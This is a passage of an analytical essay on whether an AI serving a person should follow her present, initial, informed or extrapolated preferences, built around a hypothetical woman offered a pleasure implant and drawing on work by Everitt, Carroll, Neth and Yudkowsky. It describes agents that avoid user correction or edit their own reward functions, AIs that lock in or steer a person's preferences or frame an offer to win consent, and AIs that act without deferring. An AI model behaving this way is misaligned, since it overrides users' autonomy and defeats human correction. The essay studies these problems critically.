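In a later interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong said that human values are "clearly not pieces of a single, well-defined full human utility function". He did not know whether designers should start with everyday values and fit them to people's wishes about their values, or start with those wishes and work down to everyday values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that alignment should treat preferences as basic.

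An AI that follows present preferences therefore needs a method for resolving conflicts among them, and reasonable methods could lead to different decisions about the button. Here, the AI could wait until morning to see whether Marta still wanted to be connected, since a night's delay would do her little harm.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse a precise version of the rule, though they apply it to the AI's own reward function instead of a person's. An ordinary reward-maximising agent tries to maximise

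Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. The agent can increase this sum by changing Θ_t to something easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues replace the sum with

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k),

where k is the moment at which the agent decides. The agent now judges every future state by the reward function it has when it makes the decision, so making a later function more generous gains it nothing. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as simulating the likely results of a plan and scoring them by the "current or initial" reward function. Those two options turn out to differ a great deal for Marta.

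Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also edit the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent edits the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

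An agent that judges by its current reward function has no reason to make that edit, but whether it avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a correction would make it collect diamonds later, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say that the better design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

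Suppose we replace the agent's reward function with Marta's. An AI that expects to serve whatever she wants next year has a reason to keep her wants as they are. It might, for example, keep her away from a friend who would persuade her to give up teaching for sculpture.

Planning as though today's preferences will always guide the AI's actions does not fully solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the AI does. Marta's preferences are not private, because she acts on them herself. If she came to prefer sculpture, she would leave her job whatever the AI did. By her present preferences that would be a loss, so the AI would still have a reason to stop her from changing her mind.

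They also assume that the reward function scores only states of the world, not later reward functions. But Marta may care today about what sort of person she becomes. So their result, that such an agent has no reason to interfere with its own reward function, does not apply to an AI that serves a person.

### Lock-in

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the rule for people directly. They use a dynamic-reward model, in which the person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can change it. Their initial-reward objective tells the AI to maximise

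Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the AI's action and θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start. The AI uses that starting point to judge everything that follows, including events long after the person has changed.

Developers could adopt this objective unintentionally by learning a user's preferences once, then training an AI to satisfy them over many conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot learns to encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later.

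An AI could instead update as the person changes, always serving their latest preferences. The table applies both versions to Marta, who has one reward function when connected and another when unconnected. We assume that the updating AI does not try to prevent her preferences from changing.

| Situation | AI that serves her latest preferences | AI that keeps to the preferences it first learned |
|---|---|---|
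| Marta is unconnected when the AI first learns her preferences | Leaves her unconnected | Leaves her unconnected |
| Somebody else then connects her | Keeps her connected | Disconnects her despite her protests |
| Marta is already connected when the AI first learns her preferences | Keeps her connected | Keeps her connected |
| The implant then fails, and she wants to teach again | Lets her teach | Reconnects her |

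The last row is a case of lock-in, which means keeping a person to the preferences they had at one time, even after they would have changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, its best plan is to keep showing him the content. If he recovered, it would draw him back in, regardless of his new preferences.

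Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time might not help, because he would say he wanted to stay in the influenced state for as long as the AI kept him there. Once connected, Marta would also say she wanted to stay, however often the AI checked.

Both versions of the rule protect Marta from the implant if the AI meets her before connection, and both keep her connected if it meets her afterwards. The AI could instead always use the preferences she had before connection. That seems sensible, but not simply because those preferences are older. If the oldest preferences always took priority, an AI would hold a woman of forty to what she wanted when she was six. The AI therefore needs some basis other than the age of a preference for giving the change caused by the implant less respect than the changes that come with growing up.

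### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can keep that person as they are, through lock-in, but it can also change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

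The paper gives Derek's later evaluation of this life as −10 per time step. Suppose each step is a year and, by his present preferences, a year as a poet is worth 10 and a year of his ordinary life is worth 0 (these two values are invented for illustration). Over ten years, the AI counts 100 for poetry and 0 for leaving him alone, so it turns him into a poet and keeps him one. His later evaluations of those same years total −100. The AI would make the same choice if they were −1,000 per year, because its calculation doesn't use them.

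Derek's preferences changed because of the life he had asked for, not because the AI was trying to change them. Even so, every plan that is best by his initial preferences changes them, so the objective contains an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues conclude that an AI that ignores a person's later reward function may still change it.

Derek has accepted that poetry might not make him happy, so a defender of the rule could say that the AI is respecting his ambition. But accepting some unhappiness is different from accepting ten years of work that he hates. If Derek minds the prospect of hating his work, his present reward function should include that. If that lowers the value he places on each year as a poet from 10 to 6, the AI still goes ahead. If it lowers the value to −2, the AI leaves him alone.

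The rule therefore protects Derek's future self only as far as Derek cares about him now. People often care too little about how they will feel in ten years. An AI that followed his preferences as they changed would at least let him stop once he hated poetry, but it could still have a reason to start him on that path.

The same thing could happen with an implant. Suppose a man eagerly asks for one that would make him crave stimulation he didn't enjoy. He understands this and doesn't much care. An AI that follows present preferences, and so doesn't force bliss on Marta, would give him the implant.

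### Following preferences and asking permission

An AI could follow Marta's present preferences without speaking to her, by predicting them. Asking her permission is a different requirement. She might want a surprise party that she has never agreed to or, out of politeness, agree to a party she doesn't want.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) describes an influential argument, made by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, that a well-designed AI would choose to ask the person before acting. Their model, the Off-Switch Game, has an AI that aims to do what is best by a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The AI can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person approve or reject it. A rejection has the same effect as switching the AI off.

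Stuart Russell illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. The expected value of asking is

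0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

so Rob asks. The general theorem is that if the person approves every action that is good by her preferences and rejects every bad one, asking is never worse than acting or doing nothing. It is strictly better if the AI thinks that the action could be either good or bad for her.

### Neth's objections

Neth first questions whether an AI would always value what it could learn by asking. The argument that it would assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs in the standard way. An agent whose decision theory gives special weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Real systems also lack the computing power to update perfectly in every case, and an AI that knows it might update wrongly can sometimes have a reason to refuse free information.

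His other objection applies even to an AI that updates perfectly. Suppose Rob is more optimistic and thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking immediately is now worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage is only half a point, so small doubts about Alice's answer can remove it. She might lie, deceive herself or simply be misheard. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, the value of asking becomes

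0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once the chance of error, ε, exceeds about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book the hotel without asking Alice than to defer to her. Rob would still gain nothing by ignoring free information, but deferring requires it to do what Alice says as well as listen. If the chance of error is 2 per cent, Rob could listen to her answer and book the hotel anyway.

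One reply is that Rob is right not to defer when Alice's answer is probably wrong. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the model was supposed to make AI systems safe even when designers couldn't specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard.

This objection is especially serious for wireheading if Wei Dai is right that people may misjudge the worth of a pleasure they have never felt. Suppose the AI has Rob's optimistic beliefs about Marta's implant and thinks that people in her position give the wrong answer one time in five. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.2 = 32.3, while connecting her without asking is worth 40, so the AI would connect her without asking. Neth points out that even rare failures to defer can be disastrous when the effects are irreversible,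 and his examples include permanent changes to people's preferences.

### Can the AI choose the answer?

The wireheading case also removes the AI's main reason for asking. In the Off-Switch Game, asking is useful because of what the AI learns. But Marta's AI can already predict the answers she would give before and after connection, so it would learn nothing new about her preferences by asking at either point.

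The Off-Switch Game also assumes that asking does not change what the person wants. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that Rob could have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, but he sets this aside. An AI that benefited from Marta's approval could technically get her permission by describing the implant as a rest cure, making the offer on her worst evening of the year, or giving her a free hour before asking.

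Designers could require the AI to ask before doing anything that might change Marta's preferences, and to treat a refusal as final. This would protect her from connection without consent, but only if the AI had no reason to steer her towards agreeing. If it judged its options by what she wanted before the conversation, and those preferences rejected the implant, getting her to agree would bring it no closer to its goal. Asking would still be useful, because real AI systems make wrong predictions and her answer could reveal one.

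If someone else has already connected the person to the implant, asking her permission to remove it would leave it in place, because she would refuse every time the AI offered to switch it off.

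## Should the AI follow what the person would want after knowing the experience?

Marta is refusing a pleasure she has never felt, so her refusal may rest on a poor guess about what it is like. An AI that follows her present preferences would respect the refusal anyway. The obvious correction is to follow her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew what the pleasure was like. Philosophers have worked on this idea since the nineteenth century, mostly to explain what is good for a person. An AI would need a procedure for finding those preferences, which is difficult because Marta would have to learn what the implant is like without otherwise changing.

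### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that to compare two pleasures we should ask people who have experienced both. If all or nearly all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) states the underlying idea for any two options. If someone fully acquainted with both prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being.

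Marta doesn't qualify as a judge today, because she has experienced teaching but not the implant. Once connected, she would have experienced both and would prefer the implant. Taken literally, the test supports connecting her.

Following what the person would want after knowing the experience also favours anti-wireheading. The man rewired to cling to his agony knows both agony and ordinary life, and he prefers the agony. So knowing both options can't be enough to justify following a person's preference. The preference also has to be a response to what the options are like, and his came from the rewiring.

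Mill had to explain why some people who have known the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He thought these people had usually lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which he compared to a delicate plant that dies without nourishment. He doubted that anyone equally able to enjoy both had ever calmly preferred the lower.

This suggests that a judge must also still be able to enjoy both options. If Marta no longer enjoyed teaching after her connection, she would be as poor a judge as a wine taster who has lost her sense of smell. If she still enjoyed it and preferred the implant anyway, her preference would count for more, though it might come from a craving the device had created.

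A former wirehead whose old wants had returned would probably be a better judge than a current one. The woman with the thalamic electrode sometimes wanted the device and sometimes wanted help resisting it, so her answer would have depended on when she was asked. Even a panel of former wireheads could only tell the AI what they themselves preferred. That would be a good guide to what Marta would want only if they had cared about their old lives as much as she cares about hers.

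### A self with full information

Full-information accounts replace Mill's panel with the person herself. As Sobel describes them, they take someone as she is and improve only her information about the world and about what her options would be like. Richard Brandt's 1979 version tests which of her desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant available facts. To apply it to Marta, the AI would repeatedly have her picture, as vividly as possible, what connected life and teaching each involve, and see whether she still refused.

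Loeb (1995) objects that, on Brandt's account, what a person ends up wanting can depend on how the information is presented. Informed desires appeal to people because they seem better, but a procedure that accepts whatever desires the exposure causes can't guarantee that they are better. Fifty vivid descriptions of bliss might wear Marta down as an advertisement would, even though she learned nothing after the first.

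The philosopher David Enoch asked why, if a person's good depends on her desires, we should improve those desires at all. We check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch argued that people who ground a person's good in idealised desires have no comparable reason for idealising them. In his view, it isn't enough that idealising gives the right answers, because many theories could be made to give them.

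Sobel replies that information gives the person a more accurate understanding of what she is choosing. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours and varies the order, so that traces of toothpaste don't spoil the first one. The tester can do this without any opinion about which flavour she should prefer.

Sobel's reply also gives the AI a reason to leave out the craving without assuming that wireheading is bad. A craving for the implant doesn't make Marta's idea of how it feels any more accurate, so a fair test would remove it, just as a fair test of ice cream would remove the taste of toothpaste. But an ice-cream taster can rinse her mouth, and it is much less clear that someone could learn how overwhelming pleasure feels and then remove its effect on her desires.

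### Memory or alteration

The AI could give Marta a memory of the pleasure without having her experience it. Sotala argued in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* that this would not change her preferences. Remembering a happy time brings back only an abstract record and any emotions that have become attached to it, such as a faint echo of the happiness, a longing to repeat it, or sorrow that it is over. The record alone would teach Marta little that she didn't already know, and adding the longing would insert the desire the AI was supposed to test for.

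The alternative is to give Marta the full experience, which may change her standards as well as inform her. Suppose that, by her present standards, her ordinary life is worth 7 and she guesses that the implant's pleasure would be worth 3 (the numbers are invented). Knowing how the pleasure feels would correct her guess to 6, but the implant would also create 4 units of extra wanting.

| Marta's condition | Pull of the implant | Pull of ordinary life | Choice |
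|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 7 | Refuses |
| Informed but otherwise unchanged | 6 | 7 | Refuses |
| Connected | 6 + 4 = 10 | 7 | Keeps the implant |

If the correct value of the pleasure were 8 instead of 6, an informed Marta would accept the implant. She would still refuse it today and, once connected, refuse to give it up. Her informed preference therefore depends on the correct value of the pleasure, which the AI cannot infer from either choice.

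In Byrnes's account of the brain, only a reward that arrives can strengthen a desire, which explains why the two problems go together. The account also makes the alteration look less sinister. If desires are estimates of reward, someone who starts to want mangoes after tasting her first one has learned something, although her brain has changed. An AI therefore can't dismiss a preference just because experience altered the person who holds it. The alteration is a problem when it makes her want the thing more than the feeling would justify by her own standards, as the 4 extra units do.

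### Trying it and coming back

As a compromise, Marta could try the implant for an afternoon and decide a month later, once its effects have worn off. This would work only if the craving it caused faded while she still remembered the feeling accurately, and vividly enough to inform her decision without reviving the craving. That combination might not be possible. If much of what she retained was a learned desire for more, she would lose much of what she had learned as that desire faded.

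The month allowed in the trial is enough only if the extra wanting fades quickly, as it did in Nguyen and Berridge's rats. If it lasted as long as drug sensitisation can, the trial would have to allow years.

The trial also needs Marta's cooperation, and she may refuse to connect for an afternoon for the same reasons she refuses the permanent connection. If an AI could learn her informed preference only through a real trial, it would have to persuade or override her before it knew what that preference was.

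A simulated trial would avoid touching Marta's brain. The AI would run a model of her, connect it to a simulated implant, restore its old wants without deleting what it had learned, and ask for its decision. This requires the AI to be able to remove the desire that the feeling produces while keeping the knowledge of the feeling. The model would also have to predict correctly how Marta would respond to a pleasure that nobody has seen her experience.

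Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a moral problem with such models in a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A model detailed enough to have conscious experiences would be a person. In Marta's case, the AI would have connected the modeled person to find out whether Marta agreed to be connected, and would then presumably switch the model off. Yudkowsky wanted the model to be abstract enough to avoid this, but admitted he had no good idea how to evaluate conscious experiences without creating any.

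### An adviser outside both lives

The AI might instead imagine an adviser who understands both of Marta's possible lives and compares them from outside. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, your good is what you would want your actual self to want or pursue if you considered your actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

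Railton's wording matters because what the informed self wants for herself may be useless to the person she advises. If Marta knew everything about the implant, she would not want to read a guide to it, but the actual Marta might benefit from one. So the question is what the informed self would want for the uninformed one.

This can change the answer about wireheading. A smoker can long for a cigarette and still hope that her daughter never starts. Similarly, an adviser who had tried the implant and craved it might not want it for Marta if she had never been connected. Anti-wireheading also looks different, because nothing in the example implies that the man who compulsively seeks to stay in agony would wish it on the person he used to be.

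Railton's question therefore screens out a craving that concerns only one's own next dose. It doesn't help if the implant has also changed the adviser's values, so that she sincerely thinks everyone should be connected. It also correctly keeps what she has learned about the pleasure. If that pleasure is worth 8 to Marta by her present standards and her ordinary life is worth 7, the adviser should recommend the implant whether or not she craves it herself.

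The wording is also risky as an instruction to an AI. If the adviser would want Marta to want the implant, an AI that took the instruction literally could start by changing her desires.

Loeb thinks Railton's account captures the idea of improved desires better than Brandt's does, but that it also weakens the link between a person's good and what motivates her. For example, Marta might listen to the adviser and not care about the advice.

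One of Rosati's two main objections, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, is that it may be unclear why a person should take advice from an imagined self who is very unlike her. For example, a tactless woman's adviser must feel for her friends to understand how much she hurts them. If the woman can't feel for them herself, it is unclear why she should follow the advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the similar intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. If appreciating the implant required a capacity for bliss that Marta doesn't have, her adviser's enthusiasm might be equally irrelevant to her.

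Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates them, so an informed self can take these ideals into account. If Marta wishes she were more open to pleasure, that wish gives her a reason of her own to listen to her informed self. The reply is weaker if she has no such wish.

### Can one mind compare both lives?

Rosati's other objection is that no such adviser could exist. Trying liquorice ice cream hardly changes the tastes you bring to the peach. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Someone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality left with which to prefer one.

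Marta's two lives seem to conflict in this way. The adviser can appreciate teaching only if she cares whether a nine-year-old plays the left-hand part correctly, but to appreciate the connected life as Marta would live it, she has to know what it is like when nothing of that kind matters.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the approach unworkable. (His later article defends the reason for idealising but leaves the wider defence of such theories for later.) The pseudonymous writer Gwern sets out the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. An adviser who never lives a life doesn't know what it is like, but one who lives several in a row remembers the earlier lives during the later ones, so she would return to the piano after years of bliss and could not experience teaching as Marta does. Amnesia between lives would prevent that,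 but it would leave separate verdicts that might contradict one another, with no agreed way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Gwern answers that the argument works only if the adviser must never be wrong. That demand would also rule out almost any moral theory, because one can invent cases that would defeat a judge who follows it. Gwern also reports two replies from students' theses. Stephen Campbell compares lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise, as we do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, so he holds that an adviser could assess a life without adopting its point of view. But if Tupa is right and Marta has the facts, her unfamiliarity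 with the feeling isn't much of a reason to look beyond her present preferences.

Norlin's reply is the most useful for an AI. He thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible, and that the objections apply only to accounts that require the person to know everything about her options. They wouldn't apply to an account that required her to know only what she is capable of knowing. The AI needs to compare only two of Marta's possible lives, not rank them all. The wireheaded life might even be unusually easy to convey, since very little happens in it. But if Marta can't know the pleasure without being altered by it, what she is capable of knowing leaves out the one fact in dispute, and her informed preference will be close to her present one.

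Sobel also feared that an adviser used to a perfect existence would think ordinary people better off dead. In the comment about simulated people, Yudkowsky suggests that this is because people typically feel losses 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. If ordinary life is worth 7 to Marta, the implant's pleasure is worth 8 and losses count double, she refuses to be connected because she sees a gain of 8 and a loss of 7, which comes to 8 − 14 = −6. Once connected, she also refuses to be disconnected, because she sees a gain of 7 and a loss of 8, which comes to 7 − 16 = −9.

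She would therefore reject the implant, and later refuse to give it up, even if it created no craving. If the pleasure were worth only 6, the sums would be −8 and −5, and she would make the same choices. Yudkowsky would have the AI convert these feelings about gains and losses into values for the outcomes themselves before consulting the adviser. The adviser would then recommend the implant if the pleasure were worth 8 and advise against it if the pleasure were worth 6.

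### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an idealised self as the target for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would act where the results converge and our wishes cohere, and it would extrapolate and interpret those wishes in the way we want. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

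Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He gives four explanations of why handing over box A would not help Fred. They all lead to the same answer in Fred's case, but not in Marta's.

| Why Fred is better served by box B | The same test applied to Marta |
|---|---|
| Box B would make him happier | Favours connecting her |
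| He would look back and wish he had chosen B | Gives no answer, because she would be content with whichever she got |
| He wanted the diamond, and only guessed that it was in A | Favours leaving her alone if what she wants is to teach |
| He would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was | Depends on what knowing the feeling would do to her choice |

Yudkowsky's other conditions change more than what the person knows. Thinking faster covers someone who would see a simpler way to reach a banana after another week's thought. Being more the person one wished to be covers a version of Fred who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, but hatred is his motive, and he would be horrified by the decision if it faded, so the AI would leave the killing out of his volition. Similarly, if Marta refused the implant out of a shame about pleasure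 that she wished she didn't have, the AI might discount her refusal. The condition about growing up together is meant to stop the AI from extrapolating someone as if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. This counts against extrapolating Marta through years of connection, during which she might hardly speak to anyone.

An AI that extrapolates this far could justify a great deal, so Yudkowsky adds a limit. He calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. As the distance grows, the extrapolated person's approval should count for less, but her objections should keep most of their weight. If our remote future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason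 not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, the AI would have only a weak reason to connect Marta if a remote, much-improved version of her approved of permanent bliss, but a strong reason to hold back if that version warned against it.

But Yudkowsky does not give Marta a veto. He thinks that between human friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle, but he says different precautions apply to an AI. He also called his measure of distance ad hoc and expected to replace it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the whole proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

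In a later comment, he says that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that predicted motivation as a reason to give him the drug. He would rather the AI judge his future experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying whatever new desires he acquires. That brings the informed rule close to the present-preference rule. The AI corrects Marta's beliefs and reasoning, but gives any cravings she would develop only as much weight as she gives them now.

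### Extrapolated as she wishes

The clause about extrapolating people as they wish is meant to ensure this. In Yudkowsky's account, a person's volition should include only the desires and parts of her personality that she would want included. The AI must ask whether Marta wants a desire included before it asks what her extrapolated self wants. She would presumably not want a craving installed by the implant to count.

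But the AI has to decide which Marta to ask. If it asks her as she is now, her answer may rest on the ignorance and prejudices that the extrapolation was supposed to correct. If it asks the better-informed Marta, it must already have extrapolated her, which required deciding which desires to include.

The AI could look for a self that approves of the process that produced it. This test rules out some selves, but the connected Marta might pass it, because she is glad that someone connected her and would want her craving to count.

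In the 2010 discussion under *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, a commenter suggested that the AI start from your present preferences. It would work out what you would want if you had changed only in ways you currently want to change, then repeat the process for the resulting person until that person wants no further changes. The commenter soon noticed a problem with this, since the end point almost certainly depends on the order of the changes.

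In the earlier example, Marta's ordinary life is worth 7 to her, with 5 from teaching and 2 from ordinary pleasures. She guesses that the implant is worth 3, but by her standards it is worth 6. The AI considers two changes to her. One would teach her how the implant feels without giving her a craving. The other would make her calmer about wasting time, which she would like a little, but would also reduce the worth of teaching to her from 5 to 3.

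- If calm comes first, she agrees to it, since she expects still to prefer her ordinary life, by 5 to 3. Then she learns that the implant is worth 6, and she wants to be connected.
- If knowledge comes first, she compares 6 with 7 and still refuses. She now sees that becoming calmer would lead her to choose the implant, which by her present standards would cost her 1. The calm isn't worth that much to her, so she turns it down as well.

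Marta approves of every step in both sequences, and neither leaves her with a craving or a false belief. But she wants the implant after one sequence and not after the other, so requiring her consent at each stage would not settle which preference the AI should follow.

Another commenter was untroubled by this, saying there is no "One Glowing Solution" and it is enough to find something nice and tolerable. That may be fair when the end points differ over where to live or what to eat, but these two differ over whether Marta spends the rest of her life connected. When extrapolations are unpredictable, Yudkowsky advises leaving options open and waiting for people to decide. This favours not connecting Marta, at least if the connection would be permanent.

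### Choosing the authoritative self

Carroll and colleagues call this family of rules the privileged-reward objective. In their dynamic-reward model, the AI maximises

Σ R_θ\*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where θ\* is the one state of mind whose judgements count at every moment, whatever the person thinks at the time. They give coherent extrapolated volition as an example.

The formula determines what the AI should do once somebody has chosen θ\*. Using the figures in the table of Marta's three conditions, an AI that privileges the informed Marta leaves her unconnected, because 6 is less than 7, while one that privileges the connected Marta connects her, because 10 is more than 7. The mathematics doesn't favour either choice. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but they think such a function is hard to find in complex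 settings.

An AI also can't observe the ideal selves that philosophers describe. Roderick Firth, for example, required an observer who was omniscient and could perceive everything. An AI can't put Marta in that state and record her answers, so it would have to predict them, and nobody could check the prediction against her behaviour.

Even if θ\* is well chosen, Marta may not come to share those preferences. Acting on the privileged preferences can move the actual person away from them, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Derek, who hates the poet's life he once wanted. Suppose the informed Marta would approve of an hour's stimulation every Sunday, and that each hour slightly strengthens the actual Marta's desire for more. The AI would keep providing the hour and refusing a permanent connection, even as she increasingly demanded one. Whether this protects her or wrongly restricts her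 depends on whether the informed Marta's preferences should have had authority over her own.

*On the limits of idealized values* discusses the philosophical view behind such objectives, which is that something is valuable to a person because she would have certain attitudes to it after some process of idealisation. This process could be gaining full information, becoming vividly acquainted with the facts, reflecting for a long time or removing biases. Different processes can give different answers, and the essay concludes that the person must ultimately choose among them herself.

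If "you" means Marta, she must choose an idealisation before any of them has improved her judgement. If it means the AI's designers, they are choosing which version of her the AI should obey. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that the designers instead decide what a good assistant should do, using standards that everyone with a stake in the matter can negotiate and accept. Those standards might forbid an assistant to connect anyone who has refused, even if it was confident that the person would have agreed if better informed.

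## Should the AI act only where earlier and later preferences agree?

An AI that follows one version of Marta has to justify ignoring the others. To avoid choosing between them, it could act only when both the Marta who teaches and the Marta who is connected would approve.

Carroll and colleagues state this idea exactly in their dynamic-reward model. They call a policy, meaning the AI's complete plan of action, unambiguously desirable if

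EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here π is the policy and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Θ contains every state of mind the person could reach under some policy, including policies the AI never follows. EU_θ is a policy's expected total reward, scored from beginning to end by the reward function that goes with θ.

Doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that only had to pass it could stay idle forever. Carroll and colleagues therefore add an efficiency requirement and call the combined objective ParetoUD. The AI must pick a passing policy that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if it scores at least as well by every reward function and better by at least one.

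### Applying the test to Marta

Suppose the AI decides each week whether to connect Marta for that week, and her old wants return as soon as she is disconnected. It can also offer a mild treatment, a weak current that lifts her mood before work without changing what she wants. The scores for the treatment are invented, and the other scores come from an example by Carroll and colleagues.

| What the AI does that week | Score by unconnected Marta's preferences | Score by connected Marta's preferences |
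|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Connects her | −100 | 100 |
| Gives the mild treatment | 12 | −60 |

Without the mild treatment, doing nothing is the only option that passes the test. By unconnected Marta's preferences, doing nothing scores 10 a week, or 100 over ten weeks. Each week of connection scores −100 instead of 10, so k weeks of it reduce the total to 100 − 110k. Even one week fails the test, however much connected Marta would enjoy it.

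The mild treatment passes because Marta prefers it to nothing whether or not she is connected to the implant. She likes it when unconnected, and when connected she considers it a poor substitute for the implant but still better than nothing. Once the treatment is available, doing nothing is no longer efficient, so the AI has to do something for her.

However, the test applies to whole policies, so gains in some weeks can offset harm in another. Suppose the AI gives the treatment for 55 weeks and connects Marta for one. By unconnected Marta's preferences, the total is 55 × 12 − 100 = 560, the same as for 56 weeks of inaction. Connected Marta also prefers this plan to inaction, and no other passing plan beats it. ParetoUD therefore permits a week of connection that Marta would hate. Designers could prevent this by testing each week separately, but that would also rule out a painful week of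 physiotherapy that led to a year of easier playing.

### The cost of a veto

The main objection to ParetoUD is that it is too cautious. Suppose another setting of the device would turn Marta into an ascetic who thinks all comfort is corrupting, and who gives the mild treatment a 9 and no treatment a 10. The AI does not intend to use that setting, but because it could, the ascetic is a reachable self, and her objection blocks a treatment that both of the other Martas want. A more capable AI could turn Marta into more kinds of people, any of whom could object, so it might be allowed to do less.

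It is hard to see why the ascetic's preferences should count. The philosopher Krister Bykvist considers a similar case in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) and sees no reason why the attitudes a person would have in a third life should affect which of two other lives is better for her, unless those attitudes are more rational, informed or autonomous.

The veto can also block help that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. These scores are the same as Marta's, so again the AI may only do nothing. That may be right, since nudging her could be paternalistic, but a trainer isn't much use if the veto always stops it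 from nudging.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is conservative, but reply that if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. They also point out that each of the seven other objectives they compare can produce a policy worse than having no AI, by at least one of the person's reward functions.

This is a good reply when the machine only connects people to implants. It is less convincing when the objection comes from someone who will never exist, like the ascetic, because designers could build almost nothing if they had to avoid everything that some possible version of the user would dislike.

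### Is doing nothing neutral for someone already connected?

The test compares every policy with inaction, so its result depends on what happens when the AI does nothing. Suppose somebody else connected Marta before the AI arrived. If the implant runs for years without attention, she stays connected unless the AI removes it, and connected Marta can veto the removal. But if the AI has to recharge the implant every week, doing nothing disconnects her, and unconnected Marta can veto the recharging. Each version of Marta has the same preferences in both cases, so whether she stays connected depends on how long the battery lasts.

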